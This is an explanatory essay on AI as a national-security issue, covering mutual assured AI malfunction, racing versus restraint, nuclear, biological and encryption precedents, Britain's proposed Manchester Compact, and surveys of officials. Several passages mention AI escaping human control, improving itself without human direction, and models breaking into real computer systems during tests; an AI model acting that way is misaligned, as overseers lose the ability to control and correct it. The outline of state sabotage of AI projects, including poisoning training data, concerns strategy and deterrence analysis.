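Hendrycks and colleagues object that a giant government AI project would be easy to see by satellite and easy to attack, and that China would not wait for it to succeed. They propose a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to gain an AI monopoly must expect its rivals to wreck the attempt. Rivals have a motive whether they expect the project to succeed or its builders to lose control of it, because both outcomes threaten their survival.

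The threatened actions escalate in stages. Spies first read a developer's internal messages, perhaps through an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Hackers and compromised employees then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. If this fails, open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or nearby power plants. The next stage is missile strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are unlikely to be necessary. Threats against targets unrelated to AI follow. The closest precedent for the covert stage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

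This kind of deterrence requires a government to be able to distinguish a rival's bid for dominance from a data centre used to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs design their own successors without human researchers. Espionage might reveal one, but they would also like states to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections. In future, an AI inspector might examine code on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. Each side also has to know what the other will not tolerate and how far it would go in response.

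The threat of sabotage might deter governments because large data centres are so vulnerable. Nobody can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. A government that expects to lose its project before seeing any benefit has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, because a project safe from sabotage would alarm other states. They would also put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

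Sabotaging a rival's AI training runs in secret makes it harder to deter that rival. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so sabotage is easier to hide, but a government that blames bad luck for its failures will not be deterred by them. An open attack sends a clear message but could start a war between nuclear powers.

Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think leaders might risk war if a rival's AI was visibly improving at explosive speed. If so, the threat of war becomes believable only late in the race, when governments have the least time to check whether they have misunderstood what they see.

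### Whether a race creates the danger

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. A race makes sense only if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments know this. But if the advantage is that large, rivals have good reason to attack before the project is finished. The project is unlikely to stay secret, since one this large would show up in electricity use, construction and the movements of researchers. Foreign spies who got in could copy the work and erase the lead, and security good enough to keep them out would give their governments more reason to use force.

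A decisive advantage probably also requires a sudden jump in AI ability, because gradual progress would let other states catch up or intervene. A sudden jump leaves researchers the least time to learn to control the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but point out that an AI able to defeat every army would threaten its own country if it escaped.

Even an obedient superintelligence could be dangerous to the country that built it. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they doubt that American democracy would survive the victory.

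They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back:

- Holding back is worth 10*p* on average.
- Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*.

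Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even a rather suspicious government should do it.

That conclusion depends on giving a lone winner only 2. If a lone winner gets 9, holding back is better only when the rival is more likely than not to do the same. If it gets more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could make superintelligence safe with a few extra months of work, so he would presumably give victory a high value. Much of his disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is about how dangerous winning would be.

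It is also unclear how many countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the idea almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. Public statements cannot rule out a secret programme. If China is not racing now, an American rush to build superintelligence is one of the things most likely to make it start.

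### If others build it anyway

Defenders reply that a country that abstains leaves the capability to others. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger it, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example that supports this reply. Suppose the United States is about to complete a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, even though this risks the whole human species. But the example compares building only with stopping unilaterally. An inspection agreement that reduced the chance of China building a superintelligence to 5% would make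 stopping the safer choice, even for such a government.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of mass surveillance, since terrorists do not acquire a monitoring system when a government declines to build one. Bostrom argues more convincingly that a careful system begun in calm times might prevent a harsher one built in panic after an attack. He is unimpressed by scientists who excuse dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it. If their work made no difference to when the technology arrived, he observes, it would be a waste of resources.

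A country might also build the capability and promise not to abuse it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that secretly planned to dominate the world would make the same promise. It would also accept large sacrifices to look harmless, because it would have the most to gain from avoiding an attack while it was still vulnerable. Even sincere leaders cannot guarantee what their successors, or they themselves, will want once they have overwhelming power.

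Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave. A more drastic option is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. They admit that the US government is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

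They conclude that reassuring rivals is very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and more feasible if rivals doubt that such power is possible or that Washington would use it against them. If foreign governments believe Aschenbrenner's confident prediction of decisive military advantage, they become harder to reassure.

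## Comparisons with nuclear weapons, biological weapons and encryption

Proposals for deterrence by sabotage, licences for AI chips and a rapid American push to build superintelligence all borrow from nuclear history. People who doubt that controls can work often cite encryption, which the US government tried to keep from foreigners in the 1990s. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), advises policymakers to ask which historical cases a proposal relies on, openly or not.

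A historical case can show how a policy fails, or that something is possible, such as rival states letting foreign inspectors count their uranium. It is much weaker evidence of how likely either outcome is, because the nuclear age happened once and nobody can rerun it without the treaties. Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argues that comparisons remain useful even where the technologies differ, since finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is fair, but nothing can count against an analogy if similarities and differences both count in its favour. A better test is to identify what made the old policy succeed or fail and check whether AI has that feature.

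### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop its project at once. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet government saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

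The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered a different bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them. The five countries that had already tested one could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All of them could have civilian nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues think this became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

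The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works mainly by controlling material, because the basic physics of a bomb is widely known and the enriched uranium or plutonium it needs is hard to make. Governments declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors weigh it and check whether any is missing. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as enough for one bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without the measurements proving that anything was missing. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras.

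In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2025 nine had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, but Germany and Japan also had American protection, and many governments never wanted a bomb. The treaty also had serious failures. Iraq, a member, hid a weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

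Chips are a physical bottleneck for frontier AI, much as fissile material is for nuclear weapons. They are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units, but a hidden stock is harder to find because they emit no radiation. The bigger difference is that a thief can copy model weights without removing the original, so the theft does not create a shortage in an inventory as stolen plutonium does.

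Counting chips also reveals little about what a model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check, and that no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He thinks that if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare early, verifying AI agreements could become no harder than problems nuclear arms control has managed before. Both views could be right, because an inspector might confirm that a data centre has 100,000 chips without knowing whether the model on them would help someone make a virus.

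*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, gives sensible conditions for a nuclear-style regime: the AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. Training a frontier model meets the last two conditions, but running a small downloaded model does not. Time is also a problem, because the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), and AI is moving much faster.

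### The call for a new Manhattan Project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence. It wanted the executive branch to sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating for national defence. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, the proposal did not include a secret army laboratory.

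By early December 2026, Congress had not publicly created the commission's proposed programme to build general intelligence first, and private companies were still building the leading American models. The closest equivalent was the Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched in November 2025. Its founding order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but its aim is much narrower than the commission's. It connects the Energy Department's laboratories, computers and data so that AI can speed up scientific research.

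The Manhattan Project suggests that a long lead in AI would be hard to keep. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies at Los Alamos. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz also reviews, concludes that an AI project's key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for last-minute safety work.

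The early history of the atomic bomb is also a partial test of Aschenbrenner's plan to win the race and then negotiate from strength. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, proposed international control during that time, and failed to get it. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would give Washington far more power over Beijing than a few slow-to-build bombs gave it over Moscow. That may be true, but the plan then depends on a forecast about superintelligence, with little support from the 1940s.

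### Biological weapons

Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, mostly out of national self-interest. Germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A successful American programme would also have shown poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Three years later governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or stockpiling such weapons.

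Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the history of the US biological weapons programme to argue against the view that national security and the safety of humanity conflict. The United States gave up the programme partly to keep such weapons from its adversaries, and everyone else became safer as a result. They argue that a government can act alone more easily than it can organise a multilateral agreement, so national action may be a first step towards shared rules. On this view, a country might first restrict dangerous biological capabilities in its own AI models and later ask others to do the same.

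Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, before Nixon decided to renounce them, and Nixon endorsed the British draft when he announced his decision. National calculation and international diplomacy reinforced each other. American generals also did not much want the weapons they were giving up, whereas armed forces do want AI. The precedent is therefore much stronger for rules against using AI to help terrorists make pathogens than for rules against military AI.

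The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines but was part of an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

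Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that the Americans were merely hiding their programme better. Sincere restraint may therefore reassure no one if nobody can check it. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem for a country trying to show that it will not misuse powerful AI.

Inspection would have been difficult in any case. The Biological Weapons Convention bans types and quantities of germs that have no peaceful justification, so the same fermenter can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would expose commercial and biodefence secrets without catching cheats. The Chemical Weapons Convention does allow surprise "challenge inspections", but *Verifying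 International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has ever taken place.

As with biological research, intent is difficult to verify in AI because the same model can serve a vaccine laboratory or a weapons laboratory. Frontier training is easier to detect than biological weapons production because a huge data centre needs far more electricity and construction than a room full of fermenters. An agreement on very large training runs might therefore be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention, but an agreement on how people use the finished models might be just as hard.

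### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. In the early 1990s the government readily approved mass-market software for export only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days using idle computers at his institutions. Americans could use 128-bit keys at home, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possibilities.

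Officials defended the export limits on encryption by pointing to terrorists and criminals. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told Congress that unbreakable encryption would devastate the fight against both. He cited Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and kept encrypted files about a plot to blow up airliners. The example was real, but it did little to justify an export rule, because criminals in the United States could legally buy strong encryption in a shop. The limits were more useful for a different and respectable aim, which was to help intelligence agencies read foreign communications.

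The government also had no practical way to check compliance once software could travel over the internet. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. The State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a printed book of encryption code but needed a licence to export a floppy disk containing the same code.

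Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because the rules required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled 2–1 that this was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the court could decide. In 2000 a different appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the constitution protects source code as speech, but it left room for the government to regulate it. The lawsuits put pressure on the government but did not settle how far it may regulate code.

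By the late 1990s, US export limits on encryption were hurting American companies more than anyone else. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and many members of Congress wanted to lift the restrictions. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, had built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours, so a modest increase in the permitted key length was no longer a convincing compromise. New rules in January 2000 let companies export most consumer encryption products after a single review, and let programmers publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Sales to a few states that the US government accused of sponsoring terrorism remained illegal.

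An independent panel had reached much the same conclusion in 1996. Most of its members had security clearances and heard the secret evidence, but the panel still found that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It also thought the public could debate the question properly without seeing that evidence. Governments rarely allow such a check on their warnings, but one would be useful for AI. The limits also left some damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old weakened keys, which programmers had never removed.

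AI resembles encryption in that copies cost almost nothing, foreign developers are capable and most users are honest. But unlike good encryption, a frontier model can't be made by one person at home. A wrong decision about encryption could deprive the police of some evidence, whereas a wrong decision about a model that helps people make pathogens might lead to a great many deaths. Vermeer advises caution about governing AI as encryption was governed when the AI is both easy to get and very dangerous, and thinks the rules for genetic engineering might suit it better. How closely open-weight models resemble encryption depends on what the newest ones can do.

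### Why great powers rarely act for humanity

Nathan Sears's 2023 dissertation at the University of Toronto, which blames great-power rivalry for most failures to protect humanity as a whole, looks for a pattern across cases like these. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, reproduces his abstract, which names three detailed case studies: international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and artificial intelligence (from 2014). Three things, he argues, decide whether leaders think about humanity or the nation:

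- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- the power and interests of the domestic groups trying to persuade the government
- what leaders themselves believe about the threat

When these favour national security, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger.

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) uses Sears's work to criticise Aschenbrenner's national framing. It lists all ten cases and the four that count as at least partial successes. They are grouped by subject here.

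| Subject | Cases | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | International control, proliferation, nuclear winter, prohibition | Proliferation, nuclear winter |
| Climate | Global warming, climate emergency | None |
| Biological weapons | Biological weapons | Biological weapons |
| Ozone layer | Ozone hole | Ozone hole |
| Biodiversity | Biodiversity loss | None |
| AI | Artificial intelligence | None so far |

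Four successes in ten cases give some grounds for hope, but the cases are not independent, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The AI case is also unfinished. The results also depend on how success is defined. The Biological Weapons Convention looks like a success as a signed treaty, but much less so judged by whether the Soviet Union stopped making anthrax. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) applies a stricter standard and finds that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded.

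Sears defines failure as a warning about humanity's survival that does not produce a sufficient response from states. This definition risks circular reasoning. If a researcher decides that the national framing "won" because states did too little, the framing will seem to explain every failure. The researcher has to judge the framing from what leaders said and believed beforehand, and only then look at what they did. Sears's three conditions help, since historians can study them separately from the outcome. The choice of cases also limits the analysis, because all ten are threats that somebody presented as a danger to humanity. They leave out dangers that governments dealt with quietly, through ordinary regulation or for national reasons, which are the cases needed to test Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's claim about stepping stones.

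Rivalry may not be the whole explanation either. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears and puts more weight on timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. Harry Truman was only half persuaded that it needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around nuclear weapons and found them very hard to give up. If the same happens with AI, waiting for agreement about the threat could mean waiting until armies and economies depend on the technology.

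### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" of shared rules for AI, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to at its summit in Manchester on November 27–28, 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must also serve the public, which includes keeping it "out of the hands of bad actors".

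Terrorists and criminals appear only in the last of these. Burnham's main worry is that AI will start to improve itself without human direction, which threatens every government at once. In Sears's terms this is a promising framing, because the danger is the technology and no country has to be cast as the enemy. But Burnham, like Truman in 1946, has only tentative evidence of the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute told him that AI could outrun people's ability to control it, but that this remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

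Britain did something similar at Bletchley Park in 2023, when it persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign a declaration on AI risks. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* noted that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. The new guardrails would go further by having outsiders check companies. But none would give one country the right to inspect another's data centres, so governments would have to trust each other to comply, as they did with biological weapons.

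The American position is the most obvious obstacle. In September 2026 all the G20 members backed a US-led approach that favours existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The same month Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He has also made beating China in AI a national-security priority. Burnham may still get signatures on a voluntary text. Persuading Washington and Beijing to let someone else check what their companies are building would be harder, since each may want the other to go first. Deogin notes that the Baruch Plan failed partly for this reason, because the Soviet Union would not agree to stop building a bomb until the Americans gave up theirs.

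## How officials, companies and security professionals describe the threat

Burnham describes AI as a danger to every country, while Trump describes it as a contest that the United States has to win. Researchers have tried to measure how common each description is by coding official documents and asking security professionals what worries them. Their results also help clarify whether people who warn about dangerous actors mean terrorists or China.

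### Official documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected their 25 American texts from government bodies, scientists and technical organisations, and the press (CNN and The New York Times). For the government texts, they searched departments' websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They then labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took some codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

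"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 appearances, and "risk" came next with 1,135. "Militarization" appeared 575 times, "regulation" 457 and "adversary" 255. The pairings are more informative:

| Code | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "catastrophic" | With "adversary" | With "terrorism" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 | 7 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 | 2 |
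| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

"Regulation" appeared 66 times with "risk" but only once with "adversary". "Militarization" appeared 18 times with "adversary" and never with "catastrophic". These counts fit the conclusion that American institutions have two ways of talking about AI, one about enemies and one about hazards.

The clearest contrast is between Biden's 2023 executive order and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress. "Militarization" made up 1.60% of the codings in the order and 10.67% in the commission's report, while "regulation" made up 20.32% and 3.34%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the institutions' different jobs, which is plausible. But "militarization" had its highest share, 43.7%, in a briefing on AI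 and national security from the Congressional Research Service, which writes neutral background papers for legislators. That share probably reflects the briefing's subject. The code only marks a passage as being about military matters, so a text opposing military AI could score just as high.

It is also unclear which report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence they coded. Their reference list gives the *Interim Report* (2019), but the final report is the likelier source because they count 696 references to China. The interim report has about 70 pages, so it would need roughly ten references per page, and its first eight pages name China four times. The final report ran to 756 pages, according to VentureBeat, so it would need fewer than one per page.

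Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also suggest that threat language came mostly from Trump's first term and risk language from Biden's, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Their main example of threat language is the commission's final report, which it published in March 2021, several weeks after Biden took office. That timing weakens the evidence further, although the commission did nearly all its work while Trump was president.

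The interim report makes both of the usual claims, warning that rival states and non-state actors will use AI against Americans and calling the adoption of AI for national security an urgent imperative. Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired the commission. Its members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business, and senior scientists from Microsoft and Google, so official language about AI comes partly from companies.

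In the whole collection, the code "security" appeared with "adversary" 25 times and with "terrorism" only seven times. This suggests that American texts express more concern about rival states than about terrorists, but the evidence is weak. An "adversary" can be a terrorist group, and the article gives no total for "terrorism". If the "terrorism" code appeared only 20 times, seven pairings with "security" would be a large share. The article also reports no test of whether a second reader would have assigned the same codes.

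Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched for documents about AI and security or risk, so their result also can't show how much of all official talk about AI concerns security. Their search would have missed a farming department's plan for crop-monitoring software, for example. Even so, two of the 25 texts contained no security framing, including a 2024 speech on AI and development by the secretary of state, Antony Blinken.

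Software can now apply this kind of scoring to far more documents. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present a tool that rates AI policy proposals on how much they emphasise each of five goals. It rates national security separately from general safety and security, which is useful because a rule against unsafe medical software has little to do with foreign enemies. They stress that the scores don't measure whether a policy would work. They also warn that scores from commercial language models vary with the model and the wording of the request.

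Chinese officials also describe AI as a security matter. Jinghan Zeng's 2021 article *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* argues that the central government does this partly to mobilise local governments, companies and researchers behind its plans. If so, some of the speeches that alarm US officials may be aimed at provincial officials in China.

### Companies and the cost of rules

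In their March 2025 suggestions to the White House for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both as examples of the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Politicians make the same argument. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose to China, but Congress did not enact the ban.

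Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, points out that this belief needs three things to be true. A lead won by dropping rules has to last, the rules have to slow companies down a good deal, and the extra speed has to make the country safer overall. Abiri thinks all three are false:

- The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Studies of environmental rules have generally found small effects on competitiveness, and sometimes more innovation.
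- Weaker oversight makes it easier for enemies to spread disinformation, for small groups to build biological weapons, and for companies to release AI that nobody can control.

The evidence on leads is the strongest part of Abiri's case, but it helps less than it seems to. If a lead lasts only a few months, a rule that delays each model by three months could use up most of it. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would care a great deal about that delay, even if most leads are short-lived. Environmental rules are also a doubtful guide, because carmakers do not usually expect one new model to permanently decide who wins. Abiri's better argument is that a country gains little from being first to build a system that its rivals can soon copy and its own developers do not fully control.

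The companies' submissions connect regulation with rivalry, but they do not show why the companies make that connection. A company could make the same argument because it feared China or because it disliked regulation.

### A new name for Britain's AI institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised it would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

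In a letter (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle told Parliament that the new name matched what the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Kyle's claim that the institute's work "won't change", reported by The Independent, was mostly right about weapons and cyberattacks, which the institute already studied. But the claim was misleading because Sunak had explicitly included bias and misinformation in that work. UKAuthority quoted a critic who welcomed action on crime but feared that many other harms would go unaddressed. Kyle's department said it handled bias through other programmes.

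Fortune (2025) wrote that the institute also seemed to have stopped looking at the danger of AI escaping human control, but in 2026 the institute was advising Burnham on that danger.

The institute's new name changed which harms it dealt with, although most of its research continued and the change involved no emergency powers. A biased hiring program can keep thousands of people from getting jobs, but it is hard to describe as a threat to the nation, so that harm was no longer the institute's responsibility once its purpose became security.

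### What security professionals fear

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who work on these problems. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with money from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. The think tank says its funders do not determine its conclusions.

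The researchers found people through their professional networks and asked them to suggest others. They sent 350 invitations, offering $150 each, and 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and more than 93% had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The sample is therefore a good guide to what Americans who work on AI and security think, but not to the views of ordinary officers or diplomats who rarely consider AI.

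Asked for the three greatest AI threats to American security, respondents most often chose:

- adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons (72%)
- automated disinformation (51%)
- weaknesses in the security of AI systems themselves (39%)
- people gradually giving up decisions to AI (39%)

The leading answer, "adversarial misuse", covers threats as different as a lone terrorist with a virus and Chinese military hackers. The 25 people who answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes were the main danger. Thirteen of them thought AI helped attackers more than defenders. Some stressed that designing a pathogen is easier than growing, storing and spreading one.

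Respondents also saw AI as a defence. Cybersecurity and defence were among the areas that 78% said would benefit most, and 73% named intelligence analysis and early warning. When the researchers asked what was missing from defences against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% laws and regulations.

On average, these professionals are more cautious than the White House or the companies in their submissions. On speed versus safety, 38% wanted an even balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Most (61%) wanted the United States to seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 54% thought AI would make escalation between the United States and China more likely. Nearly all (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 52% supported a ban on AI in mass surveillance.

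According to the survey's foreword, most respondents rate the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But that claim is based on 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Only 45% of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, while another 16% put both in the same range. Many of the other 55 respondents said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

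Low participation could also change the headline results. About 80 of the 111 respondents ranked misuse in their top three. Among all 350 people invited, the share could range from 23%, if none of the other 239 would have done so, to 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but people who think concern about AI is overblown had less reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions. Everyone also saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top. The report's figures are sometimes inconsistent too. It gives the share who rated testing and evaluation as effective as 79% in one place and 74% in another.

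The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The answers may also be out of date, because the survey closed before AI companies disclosed in late July that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

A workshop in Ottawa gives a view from a country that has little prospect of winning an AI race. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held it in March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five possible situations in 2030:

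- AI progress stalls.
- AI advances well beyond today's systems but stays below human level, which leaves society vulnerable to misuse and disruption.
- Several powers control superintelligent systems.
- One power controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control the superintelligence that exists.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, lists attacks by rogue actors as one of six main risks. The others include war between AI powers and "global tyranny" under whoever controls the technology. The two Canadian organisers consider any monopoly on superintelligence a danger, including an American one, which an American strategist might see as victory. They recommend limits on AI that could help malicious actors cause a catastrophe. They also want no one to build human-level or superintelligent AI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

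The workshop cannot show how likely any of this is. Its organisers chose situations that would bring out neglected dangers, and sent participants a background paper on them beforehand. A group that spends a day discussing uncontrollable superintelligence will naturally make recommendations about it. The report may not reflect every participant's views, and because the discussion was confidential, outsiders cannot tell what the intelligence officials thought.

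### Whether the language creates what it describes

Several critics argue that security language also shapes the situation it describes. In a 2018 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave argued that the language of a race could be harmful in itself, because it makes cooperation harder and encourages developers to neglect safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that China is racing for superintelligence, returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

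Claims about an AI "race" are hard to assess because the word covers several contests. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence noted in 2019 that China had declared its intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. This is good evidence that China wants better AI companies and weapons, but poor evidence that it has a project to build superintelligence. A warning about being overtaken "by 2030" can easily suggest that it does.

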